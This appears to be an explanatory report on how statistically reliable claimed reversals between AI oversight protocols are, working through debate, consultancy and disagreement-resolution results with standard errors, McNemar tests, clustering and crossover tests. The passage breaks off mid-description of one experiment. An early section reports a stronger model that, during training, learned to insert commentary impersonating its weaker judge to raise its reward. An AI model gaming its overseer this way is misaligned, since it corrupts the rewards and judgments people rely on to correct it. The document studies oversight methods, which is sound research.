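# How statistically reliable are reported reversals between AI oversight protocols?

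## Oversight protocols, judge accuracy and what counts as a reversal

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that are better at a task than the people or models checking their work. The usual ways of training a language model push it towards answers that a rater scores highly, which works as long as the rater can tell a good answer from a bad one. An oversight protocol is a procedure meant to keep this training working when the rater can no longer do that unaided, usually by showing the rater arguments or criticism from AI systems before the rater decides.

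Researchers compare protocols by counting how often a weak rater, the judge, reaches the right answer. Several comparisons have found that the better protocol changes with the task, the judge, or what the judge can see. If those findings are real, no protocol is best everywhere, and a developer has to know which conditions apply before choosing one. A developer who chose this way when the findings were mostly noise would be basing the choice on chance results from small samples.

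### Why the judge is the weaker party

Developers build each new model to surpass the last, so an older model that judges it will tend to fall behind. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, consider it a natural way to develop models to have a previous-generation model judge the next one's answers, and they built a small version of this setup. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with rewards from a smaller, frozen model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. When the judge saw only the solution, the reward kept rising while the share of correct answers eventually fell. The stronger model had learned, among other tricks, to insert commentary impersonating the judge, and did so in about 90% of cases by the time training was 30% complete. Adding a critic that attacked each solution kept the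 judge's verdicts reliable for much longer.

Most oversight experiments use finished models without training them further. They give a weak judge questions with known answers and count the correct verdicts. Studies make the judge weaker than the models it oversees in different ways. In a hidden-text condition, the debaters or the consultant can read a source text that the judge cannot. Other studies use a smaller or older model as the judge. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, gave a calculator to the arguing models but not to the judge. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited people with no expertise in the topics under debate.

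A judge without the source text mainly needs facts, which a quotation can supply, while a judge without the skill to solve the problem needs reasoning it can follow and check, which is harder to supply. A protocol could therefore plausibly do well under one handicap and badly under the other, and much of the case for reversals starts from this possibility.

### One question under four protocols

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) includes part of a debate about whether the cystic duct is the same as the common bile duct. The question comes from BoolQ, a collection of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles. The article, which the judge cannot see, says the common bile duct forms where the cystic duct meets the common hepatic duct, so the answer is no.

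Under direct answering, the judge gets only the question and the two options, so it has to rely on whatever anatomy it already knows. This is the baseline for the other protocols. If a judge does no better after hearing from a stronger model than it does alone, the protocol has not helped it.

In assigned consultancy, one stronger model reads the article and argues for an answer that the experimenters picked. The judge questions this consultant over several rounds and then decides. The 2024 study ran every question twice, once with the consultant on each side. For the bile duct question, the consultant argues in one session that the ducts are separate structures and in the other, confidently, that they are the same structure. Questioning can expose a false answer. On a question about when a program first beat a professional at Go, the consultant had to defend the wrong answer, 1996. The judge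 asked twice for the professional's name and a source, got neither, and ruled against the consultant.

In open consultancy, the consultant chooses its own side. A model that has read the article would probably choose "no" on the bile duct question, and the judge would hear only that case. For this protocol, Kenton and colleagues reused the existing assigned sessions in which the consultant was defending the answer it gave when asked directly. On the hidden-text tasks, that answer was correct 88% of the time.

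In debate, two copies of the stronger model argue for opposite answers, by default over three rounds. In the printed example, one debater quotes the article's sentence about the two ducts joining and concludes that the cystic duct is part of the common bile duct, and hence the same thing. The opponent quotes the same sentence as proof that there are two ducts. Software checks each quotation against the article and shows the judge whether it matches. The first debater shortened the sentence with an ellipsis, so the software marks that quotation as unverified.

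*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses a variant of debate in which a proposer writes a solution and a critic chooses whether to agree with it. The judge then rules on whether the solution is correct.

The choice between assigned and open consultancy can determine whether debate or consultancy scores higher. On the hidden-text tasks above, a judge who always believes the consultant scores 50% under assigned consultancy and 88% under open consultancy. If the same judge scored 75% after a debate, a figure chosen only for illustration, debate would lead assigned consultancy by 25 points and trail open consultancy by 13.

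Researchers disagree about which version of consultancy is a fair baseline for debate. Kenton and colleagues concede that assigned consultancy is probably a weak baseline, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. Elasky and colleagues prefer open consultancy for that reason. Sudhir and colleagues object to the open version as well, because current models mostly choose the truth, so a judge who trusted them blindly would score very well while providing no oversight. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, point out that consultancy also matters in practice, since a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already acting as a consultancy judge. A finding that debate beats consultancy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version was tested.

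### From an experiment to a grid

An experiment of this kind measures the judge's accuracy, the share of questions it gets right, for each combination of protocol, task and judge. Each combination is called a cell. Kenton and colleagues used four judge models and nine tasks, with 128 questions from each task. Only one judge could process images, so the one task with images had one judge and the other eight tasks had four. This gives 33 pairs of task and judge, each with an accuracy for debate, assigned consultancy and direct answering.

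The accuracy gap is judge accuracy in one of those cells minus judge accuracy in another that has the same task and judge but a different protocol. Comparing debate with direct answering across the whole study therefore yields 33 accuracy gaps. Some studies report a related quantity. Carro and colleagues, for example, mostly compare a judge's answers before and after a debate. The earlier answer is unaided, so the change resembles a gap between debate and direct answering, not one between debate and consultancy.

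*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides a smaller grid of such results, comparing debate with a cooperative protocol called disagreement resolution. In disagreement resolution, two stronger models that gave different answers look for the exact point on which they differ, and either may adopt the other's answer. In debate, both must defend their original answers to the end. The table gives the results with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the stronger models. All three tasks consist of expert-level multiple-choice questions, and those in the third task come from Humanity's Last Exam.

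| Task | Questions | Judge | Debate (%) | Disagreement resolution (%) | Accuracy gap, resolution minus debate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 126 | GPT-4o-mini | 63.9 | 67.5 | +3.6 |
| GPQA | 126 | Gemma-3-4B | 50.0 | 65.9 | +15.9 |
| SuperGPQA | 153 | GPT-4o-mini | 68.3 | 64.7 | −3.6 |
| SuperGPQA | 153 | Gemma-3-4B | 52.0 | 64.7 | +12.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 88 | GPT-4o-mini | 34.7 | 38.6 | +3.9 |
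| Humanity's Last Exam | 88 | Gemma-3-4B | 44.3 | 37.5 | −6.8 |

Percentages make these gaps look more reliable than they are. The −6.8 in the bottom row is a difference of six questions. Gemma-3-4B was right on 39 of 88 questions after debate and 33 after disagreement resolution.

### Standard error, interval, p-value and power

The questions in a study are a sample, and a different sample would have given a different accuracy gap between protocols. One result can illustrate the four statistical terms that describe how much this matters. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash judge the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro's solutions to 120 logic puzzles. The judge's accuracy was 10.8 percentage points higher after debate than after open consultancy, a net difference of 13 puzzles.

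The standard error is the typical distance between a measured gap and the true gap, which is the gap we would measure with an unlimited number of similar puzzles. The interval that Elasky and colleagues report implies a standard error of roughly 3.2 points.

The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from +5.0 to +17.5 points, or from 6 to 21 puzzles. If the study were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true gap.

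The p-value is 0.001, which means that if the two protocols were equally good, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear in about one study in a thousand. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05, which nearly always coincides with a 95% interval that excludes zero.

Power is the probability that a study will get a significant result when a true gap of a given size exists. If debate's true advantage on these puzzles were 5 points and the standard error stayed at 3.2, a study of 120 puzzles would reach significance only about 35% of the time. Researchers usually aim for 80%. A non-significant result from a study with 35% power is close to uninformative, because the study would produce one most of the time even if the advantage were real.

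All of these figures reflect only the chance variation in which questions were sampled. A different prompt or answer order could also change the gap, and the interval doesn't account for either.

### Three claims that sound alike

"The better protocol depends on the judge" can mean at least three things, and papers slide between them easily.

A reversal occurs only when the true accuracy gap changes sign, so that one protocol is better with one judge and worse with another. Opposite signs in a table are weak evidence of this, because if the two protocols were equally good with both judges and the errors were independent, the measured signs would still differ about half the time. On Humanity's Last Exam, the measured gap was +3.9 points with GPT-4o-mini and −6.8 with Gemma-3-4B, but both 95% intervals include zero. The evidence from SuperGPQA is somewhat stronger. Disagreement resolution's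 lead with Gemma-3-4B is significant there, but debate's lead with GPT-4o-mini is not, so it remains open whether debate is better with that judge.

It can also mean that the gap changes size but keeps its sign. On GPQA, disagreement resolution led by 3.6 points with one judge and by 15.9 with the other, Gemma-3-4B. If those were the true values, the protocol would matter far more for Gemma-3-4B, which might help explain why it works. Cost aside, a developer would still pick disagreement resolution for both judges, whereas a reversal would mean picking a different protocol for each.

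A reported reversal can also mean only that the gap is significant in one condition and not in another. On tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, Kenton and colleagues found debate ahead of direct answering with GPT-3.5 as judge (p = 0.037) and no significant difference with Gemini Pro 1.0 (p = 0.1). Having one p-value below 0.05 and one above it does not alone show that the two gaps differ, let alone that they have opposite signs. Similarly, Elasky and colleagues found that debate significantly beat open consultancy in three of five pairings of debater and judge, and found no effect in the other two. Debate's advantage may well be smaller in those two pairings, but finding no effect does not show that consultancy did better.

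A convincing reversal therefore needs separate evidence of a positive gap in one condition and a negative gap in the other. The literature contains five main candidates, some of which are reported only as the disappearance of an advantage.

- **Source text:** Kenton and colleagues found that debate usually beats direct answering when the judge cannot see the text, with mixed results when nothing is hidden.
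- **Judge strength:** in the same 2024 study, debate helped one middling judge on tasks with nothing hidden, while the weakest and strongest judges did better alone.
- **Human and model judges:** Carro and colleagues report that debate makes people more accurate, leaves most model judges about where they were and makes some worse.
- **Debate and consultancy in successive studies:** human judges did better after debate in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), whereas Carro and colleagues found no such lead with a model judge.
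- **Debate and collaborative protocols:** Jiang and colleagues report that disagreement resolution wins with the weakest judges and debate with stronger ones.

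## How uncertain an accuracy gap is on a small question set

Kenton and colleagues used only 128 questions per task. With so few, chance in which questions are sampled can shift an accuracy gap by several points, enough to change its sign if the true gap is small. The size of the shift depends on how often the two protocols lead the judge to different results on the same question, which can't be worked out from accuracy percentages alone.

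### From one accuracy to a paired gap

Suppose a judge answers 128 questions twice, once alone and once after a debate, with these invented results:

| | Right alone | Wrong alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right after debate | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Wrong after debate | 12 | 36 | 48 |
| Total | 72 | 56 | 128 |

The judge scores 62.5% after debate and 56.3% alone, so debate leads by 8 questions, or 6.3 points.

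Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard-error formulas for results like these. Each question scores 1 or 0. If the true accuracy is p, a single score has variance p(1 − p), and the average of n independent scores has a standard error of

√( p(1 − p) / n ).

That gives 4.3 points for the accuracy after debate and 4.4 for the accuracy alone.

If the two accuracies came from two separate sets of questions, their errors would be independent and the variances would add:

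√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ).

The result is 6.1 points, for a 95% interval of about ±12 around the gap.

But the judge answered the same questions both times, and a hard question tends to be hard under both protocols. A paired comparison uses this by subtracting question by question. The difference is +1 on the 20 questions that only debate got right, −1 on the 12 that only the unaided judge got right, and 0 on the other 96. The average difference is the gap, Δ. The squared difference is 1 on every question where the protocols disagree and 0 elsewhere, so its average is the discordance rate, d, here 32/128 = 0.25. A variance is the average square minus the square of the average, and so the standard error of a paired gap is

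√( (d − Δ²) / n ).

For the invented experiment, the standard error is 4.4 points and the interval runs from about −2 to +15. The Δ² term hardly matters unless the gap is large. As a rule of thumb, 128 questions with a discordance rate of 0.25 give a standard error of about 4.4 points and an interval of about ±8.7 points, so a measured lead of 5 points on a set this size is compatible with no lead.

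The discordance rate of 0.25 is an assumption, and the result is sensitive to it. If the two verdicts on each question were unrelated, the accuracies in the table would produce a rate of 0.48. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared over a hundred thousand pairs of language models and found that the paired variance is usually close to p(1 − p). That would put d near 0.25 at about 50% accuracy and near 0.19 at about 75%. Wang tested models on coding, mathematics and similar skills, and judges reading debates may behave differently. The interval that Elasky and colleagues report for debate against open consultancy implies a rate of only about 0.13, if each puzzle got one verdict per protocol. At that rate, 128 questions would give ±6.2 points.

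Some of the discordance comes from chance rather than from the protocols, because the models produce their text partly at random. A judge that sees the same question twice under the same protocol will sometimes change its verdict. Wang calls this prediction noise, distinguishes it from the data noise that comes from the choice of questions, and finds that prediction noise is typically the larger of the two in paired comparisons. Researchers can reduce it by running each debate several times and averaging the results. In one of Miller's examples, where question difficulty is spread evenly, two runs per question cut the variance of an accuracy by a third, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. Miller advises against lowering the models' sampling temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, because doing so changes the behaviour under study and can turn removable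 noise into noise between questions, which averaging over runs cannot remove.

### McNemar's test and item resampling

The 96 questions on which the protocols agree say nothing about which one is better. McNemar's test therefore ignores them. If the protocols were equally good, each discordant question would be a coin toss, so the test asks how surprising the observed split would be for that many tosses. With b questions won by one protocol and c by the other, the statistic is

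z = (b − c) / √(b + c).

A split of 20 to 12 gives z = 1.41 and a p-value of 0.16. With 32 discordant questions, the split has to reach 22 to 10, a gap of 9.4 points, to be significant under the standard version of the test.

Even then, whether the gap counts as significant depends on the version of the test. For a 22 to 10 split, the standard version gives p = 0.034, while the exact version, which adds up coin-toss probabilities directly, gives 0.0501, just above the 0.05 threshold. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared the versions across 9,595 scenarios and found the exact one too conservative, with a false-positive rate well below the intended 5%. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. Its false-positive rate never exceeded 5% in their scenarios, and it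 gives 0.035 here. Not all software uses it. *evalci*, a Python library for comparing language models that Chandrahas (2026) released, uses the exact version below 25 discordant questions and a continuity-corrected one above that, which would give 0.052 for this split.

Item resampling, or the bootstrap, reaches nearly the same answer without a formula:

1. List the 128 questions, keeping the two verdicts on each question together.
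2. Draw 128 questions from the list at random, putting each one back after drawing it. Some questions will come up two or three times, and about 37% won't come up at all.
3. Calculate the accuracy gap in this new set.
4. Repeat many times, say 10,000, and sort the gaps.
5. Cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. What remains is the 95% interval.

The first step keeps each question's verdicts together because redrawing the questions separately for each protocol would discard the pairing and give the wider interval of about ±12.

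Wang shows algebraically that the resampled gaps have variance (d − Δ²)/n, so the bootstrap and the formula agree. McNemar's test agrees with both when the gap is small. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages. It is more useful for scores that aren't averages, such as F1.

On small question sets, intervals from both the standard-error formula and the bootstrap tend to be too narrow. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of test results with known true accuracies. At 100 questions, the usual 95% interval for a single accuracy contained the true value 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also contained the true value too rarely, as did the usual paired intervals for a gap when there were few questions. They recommend Bayesian intervals instead. The shortfall is modest at 100 questions or more, so the ±8.7 is roughly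 right but slightly too narrow.

### What a significant result means when the true gap is small

With an interval of ±8.7 points, a gap has to measure at least 8.7 points to count as significant. If the true gap is 1 point, every significant result will therefore be wrong by a wide margin, and some will point the wrong way. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, proposed two measures of this problem. The wrong-sign rate is the share of significant results that have the wrong sign, and the exaggeration ratio is the average size of a significant result divided by the true effect. Here are the figures for a standard error of 4.4 points, assuming that errors follow a normal distribution:

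| True gap (points) | Chance of a significant result | Significant results with the wrong sign | Average size of a significant gap (points) | Exaggeration ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6% | 26% | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 3 | 10% | 4% | 10.7 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 20% | 0.5% | 11.1 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 62% | under 0.1% | 12.7 | 1.3 |

In the first row, the measured gap exceeds +8.7 about 4.1% of the time and falls below −8.7 about 1.4% of the time. So 5.6% of studies find a significant gap, and in about a quarter of those the worse protocol appears better.

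Wrong signs quickly become rare as the true gap grows, but exaggeration persists. A developer might care about a 5-point lead, but a 128-question study that detects one will report 11 points on average. The average significant gap is nearly the same in the first three rows, so a reported gap of 11 points does little to distinguish a true gap of 1 point from a true gap of 5.

Gelman and Carlin illustrate the problem with a study of nearly 3,000 people, which found that attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely to have a daughter. The standard error was 3.3 points, and the literature on sex ratios suggested a true difference of 1 point at most. If the true difference were 1 point, a statistically significant result would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and exaggerate the difference eightfold. The calculation needs a plausible true effect from outside the study, because the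 study's own estimate is in doubt. Such evidence is scarce for oversight protocols, so the table is better read as a set of scenarios.

*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that these two measures are less useful than they seem, both for designing studies and for interpreting them. It proposes testing against the smallest effect that would matter instead of against zero. If a developer would ignore leads below 3 points, a study with this standard error would have to measure a lead of about 11.7 points (3 plus 8.7) to show that the lead is worth acting on. This test answers the developer's question more directly but is harder to pass.

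### Questions that share a story or topic

So far every question has counted as a separate piece of evidence. Reading-comprehension sets often ask several questions about one story, though, and if debate happens to work well on that story, it may win all of them. Statisticians call such a group a cluster. The standard correction multiplies the variance by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of questions per cluster and ρ is the correlation between results within a cluster. As *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains, intervals then widen by the square root of the design effect.

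If 100 questions are split evenly across 10 topics and the discordance rate is 0.25, a calculation that ignores the topics gives a standard error of 5.0 points and an interval of ±9.8 points. If the within-topic correlation ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, the interval grows to ±13.5 points, and the 100 questions carry as much information as 53 independent ones. At ρ = 0.2, the interval is ±16.4 points and the equivalent number of independent questions is 36.

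Plausible values of ρ vary widely. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most correlations in its field between 0 and 0.20. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of industrial maintenance advice, has about 45 questions generated from each underlying rule. Its correlation is about 0.9 and its design effect about 40, which widens an interval of ±1.2 points to ±7.5. Miller calculated clustered standard errors for real models on three popular tests. They were 3.05 times the naive ones on DROP, which has many questions per passage, and 1.10 times on RACE-H, which has about three. They were 1.88 times the naive ones on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages.

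Those three ratios are for single accuracies, and clustering by story may affect a gap between protocols less. If a story is hard, the judge does badly on it under both protocols, and subtracting one accuracy from the other removes the effect. Clustering matters for the gap only if one protocol's advantage varies from story to story. Miller gives a clustered formula for paired differences that accounts for this variation, but it requires the verdicts on individual questions.

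Miller's example of two fictional models shows how an apparent reversal can lose statistical significance after accounting for clustering. One model leads by 2.5 points on a mathematics test but trails by 3.1 on a coding test and 2.7 on MGSM. With 2,500 questions, the MGSM gap would be significant in an ordinary unpaired test. But treating the ten translations of each problem as a cluster gives a confidence interval of −6.1 to +0.7, which includes zero. The coding gap isn't significant either, so only the mathematics lead is.

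Another difficulty is that the correction has to be estimated from only ten topics. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) warns that with so few clusters, both clustered standard errors and the bootstrap that resamples whole clusters tend to understate the uncertainty. A common partial remedy is to replace the multiplier 1.96 with 2.26, the value for ten groups, which would widen the ±13.5 above to about ±15.6.

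### Twelve comparisons of disagreement resolution and debate

The study of disagreement resolution by Jiang and colleagues is a good test of these ideas because it reports a clear overall winner and a few results that point the other way. They used two pairs of stronger models, three tasks and two judges, for 12 conditions of 72 to 153 questions each. They kept only questions on which the two stronger models gave different answers and one of them was right. The last column below compares debate with double consultancy, a baseline in which both stronger models argue for their own answers at length without seeing each other's arguments.

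| Stronger models | Task | Questions | Judge | Disagreement resolution minus debate (points) | 95% interval excludes zero | Double consultancy minus debate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 | GPQA | 126 | GPT-4o-mini | +3.6 | no | −3.0 |
| | | | Gemma-3-4B | +15.9 | yes | +2.2 |
| | SuperGPQA | 153 | GPT-4o-mini | −3.6 | no | −1.6 |
| | | | Gemma-3-4B | +12.7 | yes | +9.4 |
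| | Humanity's Last Exam | 88 | GPT-4o-mini | +3.9 | no | +23.3 |
| | | | Gemma-3-4B | −6.8 | no | +12.5 |
| GLM-4.6, Kimi K2 Thinking | GPQA | 101 | GPT-4o-mini | +8.0 | yes | −2.5 |
| | | | Gemma-3-4B | +27.5 | yes | −1.6 |
| | SuperGPQA | 72 | GPT-4o-mini | +24.5 | yes | +11.1 |
| | | | Gemma-3-4B | +20.5 | yes | +10.7 |
| | Humanity's Last Exam | 80 | GPT-4o-mini | +26.2 | yes | +18.6 |
| | | | Gemma-3-4B | +21.2 | yes | +13.7 |

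Disagreement resolution leads in ten conditions, and eight of those leads have bootstrap intervals that exclude zero. The average lead is 12.9 points, but it is 21.3 with GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking and only 4.3 with GPT-4o and Claude. Several gaps are too large for sampling error to plausibly explain.

The 12 conditions are not fully independent because they share six sets of questions, 620 questions in all, and each set was used with both judges. Under disagreement resolution, the two stronger models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and the judge then accepted their shared answer 605 times out of 607. The judge's accuracy under this protocol therefore depends almost entirely on how often the stronger models agree on the correct answer. Most of the difference between judges comes from the debate protocol.

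Jiang and colleagues mark which intervals exclude zero but don't print the endpoints, so readers have to estimate the intervals for debate's two non-significant leads. If the discordance rate is 0.3, the interval is about −18 to +5 for the 6.8-point lead on 88 questions and about −12 to +5 for the 3.6-point lead on 153 questions, where negative values favor debate. The assumed rate may be too high, because the +8.0 gap on 101 questions could only have excluded zero if the variance per question was below about 0.17. The bootstrap must also have kept the pairs together. Even at 0.17, the interval for the 6.8-point lead would run from about −15 to +2.

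Debate's lead in two conditions is also roughly what chance would produce. Suppose disagreement resolution had a true lead of 4.3 points, the average for GPT-4o and Claude, in all six of that pair's conditions. With a discordance rate of 0.3, debate would still score higher about 23% of the time on 88 questions and 17% of the time on 153. We would therefore expect debate to lead in about one of the six conditions by chance.

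A second analysis further weakens the SuperGPQA result. Claude was right on 69.3% of those questions, so a judge who always sided with Claude would have beaten both protocols. Jiang and colleagues discarded questions at random until each model was right about half the time. On this balanced set, debate's 3.6-point lead became a 9.0-point lead for disagreement resolution, and the accuracy of the judge, GPT-4o-mini, after debate fell from 68.3% to 51.6%, close to chance. The percentages fit a balanced set of 94 questions. If the judge's verdicts were the same in both analyses, it had been right after debate on 56 of the 59 discarded questions, all of which Claude had answered correctly. Debate's original lead seems to come from the judge's preference for Claude's answers. The 9.0-point lead is also uncertain, with a range of about −2 to +20 points at a discordance rate of 0.3. On Humanity's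 Last Exam, balancing shrank debate's lead from 6.8 points to 2.3.

Jiang and colleagues also claim that the ranking of debate and disagreement resolution flips as judges get stronger. They added GPT-4 as a third judge, for the GPT-4o and Claude pair only, and ranked the three judges on each task by their unaided accuracy. On average, disagreement resolution led debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judges and trailed it by 3.7 and 2.8 points with the two stronger tiers. They give no confidence intervals for these averages. If the discordance rate were 0.3, each average would have a margin of error of about ±5.8 points. The interval for disagreement resolution's lead would then barely exclude zero, and the intervals for debate's two leads would include it.

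The claim has a reasonable mechanism. Jiang and colleagues prove that disagreement resolution does at least as well as debate when the judge is weak enough and the stronger models' confidence is well calibrated. But they assume that even the weakest judge picks the right side of a debate half the time, and the judges scored below 50% in seven of the 12 conditions.

The tiers are a bigger problem because the ranking is redone for each task, so each tier mixes different judges, and small differences decide which tier a judge falls in. On GPQA, Gemma-3-4B outranked GPT-4o-mini unaided by 26.2% to 24.6%, or 33 correct answers to 31. This put Gemma's 15.9-point gap in a higher tier than GPT-4o-mini's 3.6-point gap. Swapping the two judges would move the two tiers' average gaps by 4.1 points each, in opposite directions.

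GPT-4 may be the most interesting judge, but its accuracies are missing from the main results. If each tier contains one judge per task and the other gaps are those in the table above, the tier averages imply that debate led by about 9 points on average with GPT-4 as judge. The interval around that lead would exclude zero at a discordance rate of 0.3, and the lead would be better evidence for a reversal than either of debate's leads in the table. However, the weakest tier should average +6.7 instead of +6.3 unless GPT-4 was the weakest judge on at least one task, so the figures may come from slightly different runs. The verdicts on individual questions would settle whether debate had this lead.

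Jiang and colleagues discuss the comparison with double consultancy less, writing that the interactive protocols generally outperform it. That holds for disagreement resolution, which averages 62.1% against 57.0%, but not for debate, which averages 49.2% and scores lower than double consultancy in eight of the 12 conditions. The largest of these eight gaps is 23.3 points on 88 questions, and its confidence interval would exclude zero even at the highest discordance rate the two accuracies allow, 0.93. So part of disagreement resolution's advantage over debate comes from debate's poor results here. With GPT-4o and Claude, double consultancy, which shows the judge two independent arguments, averaged 59.3%, against 56.5% for disagreement resolution and 52.2% for debate.

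## Testing for a reversal instead of two separate gaps

Studies of oversight protocols usually test each accuracy gap against zero and then compare the results. Showing that two gaps differ requires testing the difference between them, and showing that they have opposite signs requires a stricter test.

### Significant with one judge but not with another

Gelman and Stern (2006) titled their objection to this habit *The Difference Between "Significant" and "Not Significant" Is Not Itself Statistically Significant*. Their complaint goes beyond the arbitrariness of the 0.05 threshold. A blog post, *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), gives the example of two identical experiments, one with p = 0.005 and the other with p = 0.2. Most readers would call the first result strong and ignore the second. The estimates are 2.81 and 1.28 standard errors from zero, so they are 1.53 standard errors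 apart. The difference between two independent estimates has a standard error √2 times that of each estimate, so its z-score is only about 1.1 (p = 0.28).

Researchers in other fields make the same mistake. *Estimation for Better Inference in Neuroscience* describes a well-known experiment in which oxytocin significantly affected how much money people transferred in a game involving trust (p = 0.04, one-tailed) but not in a game involving only risk (p = 0.98). The researchers concluded that oxytocin specifically affects trust, without testing whether the two effects differed.

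Kenton and colleagues report p-values for debate against direct answering of 0.037 with GPT-3.5 as the judge and 0.1 with Gemini Pro 1.0, which also don't show whether the two gaps have the same sign. If both gaps favored debate and had equal standard errors, z for the difference between them would be 0.3, which is no evidence that the judge matters. If debate helped GPT-3.5 but hurt Gemini Pro 1.0, z would be 2.6. The p-values would be the same in either case, so readers need the signed gaps.

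### The interaction test

Statisticians call a difference between two effects an interaction. For accuracy gaps Δ_A and Δ_B with standard errors s_A and s_B, the test is

z = (Δ_A − Δ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²).

Altman and Bland (2003), in *Interaction revisited*, apply the interaction test to trials of hormone replacement therapy. Fracture risk fell by 33% in trials of younger women (p = 0.03) and by 12% in trials of older women (p = 0.22). The difference between these effects is not statistically significant (z = −1.24, p = 0.2), so the results don't establish that the therapy works only in younger women. Altman and Bland warn that interaction tests have limited power, even in analyses that combine several studies.

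The formula also assumes that the two estimates come from different subjects, which isn't true when two judges read the same debates. If debate tends to help both judges on the same questions, the formula overstates the standard error of the difference. Researchers who have the individual verdicts can avoid this problem by subtracting one judge's gap from the other's on each question.

A significant interaction doesn't establish a reversal. Suppose each gap has a standard error of 3 points. Gaps of +12 and +2 and gaps of +5 and −5 both give z = 2.36 for the interaction, but only the second pair changes sign.

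Whether an effect changes size can depend on the unit of measurement. *Interaction and Effect Modification in Clinical and Epidemiological Studies* (2025) gives an example in which a risk factor adds 5 percentage points of risk in two groups, but doubles the risk in one and raises it by a third in the other. Similarly, if debate lifts one judge's accuracy from 50% to 55% and another's from 90% to 95%, the gaps are equal in points, but the first judge's errors fall by 10% and the second's by half. A change of sign doesn't have this ambiguity, because a protocol that lowers accuracy also raises the error rate and lowers the odds of a correct verdict.

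### Two tests for a change of sign

With two conditions, the simplest test for a reversal requires both gaps to be significant in opposite directions, each at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. This test is conservative because, even when a false positive is most likely, with one gap large and real and the other exactly zero, the zero gap will look significant in the opposite direction only 2.5% of the time.

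Gail and Simon (1985) developed a test for any number of conditions in *Testing for Qualitative Interactions between Treatment Effects and Patient Subsets*. They wanted to know when a medical treatment helps some patients and harms others, which they called a qualitative or crossover interaction. For K conditions, the test works as follows:

1. Divide each gap by its standard error and square the result.
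2. Add up the squares for the positive gaps to get Q⁺, and the squares for the negative gaps to get Q⁻.
3. Take the smaller sum, Q. If every gap has the same sign, Q is zero.
4. Compare Q with the critical value for K conditions. A larger Q is evidence that at least one true gap is positive and at least one is negative.

The critical value comes from the hardest case for the test, in which one gap is large and the other K − 1 are truly zero. Each zero gap has a 50% chance of landing on the contrary side. If h of them do, the sum of their squares follows a chi-square distribution with h degrees of freedom. The p-value is therefore a weighted average, which SAS's *The FREQ Procedure*, a software manual, also gives:

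p = Σ (from h = 1 to K − 1) of [probability of h heads in K − 1 coin tosses] × P(χ²_h > Q).

With two conditions, the Gail-Simon p-value is half the probability that a chi-square variable with one degree of freedom exceeds Q. Setting it to 5% gives a critical value of 2.71, so each gap has to be at least 1.645 standard errors from zero. With eight conditions, the critical value is about 9.29. A single dissenting judge would then need a gap of more than 3 standard errors, although several smaller dissenting gaps can reach the threshold together. The calculation needs only the gaps and their standard errors, which are the inputs to Held's R function in *Test for qualitative interaction by Gail and Simon*.

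In the study by Jiang and colleagues, debate's two leads over disagreement resolution fall well short of the test's threshold for a reversal. At an assumed discordance rate of 0.3, the leads of 6.8 and 3.6 points contribute 1.4 and 0.7 to Q, for a total of about 2.0. That would be too low even if the study had tested only these two conditions, and it tested 12.

Tests for a change of sign miss many real reversals. If the true gaps were +5 and −5 points, each with a standard error of 3 points, the interaction test would be significant about 65% of the time, the Gail–Simon test 26%, and the test that requires two significant gaps 15%. A nonsignificant result from either of the last two tests is therefore weak evidence against a reversal when the study is small.

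### The experiment with people and eight model judges

Carro and colleagues provide enough detail to run these tests on real data. They wrote a true statement and a competing false one for each of 100 subtopics, 10 from each of 10 scientific and technological topics such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of each debate over three rounds, and also served as the consultant. Each debate had two versions, one with the argument for the true statement first and one with it second, making 200 in all.

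The human results come from 507 people in five experiments. Each person answered a question before and after reading a debate or talking to a consultant. Some then discussed the question with other people or with two language models. In one experiment, the final question was about a different subtopic from the one debated, and accuracy was 58.4%, not significantly above chance. The eight model judges were GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three small open models. Carro and colleagues tested each model with and without first giving it a true or false belief about the general topic, for example that humans have never built a working supersonic aircraft.

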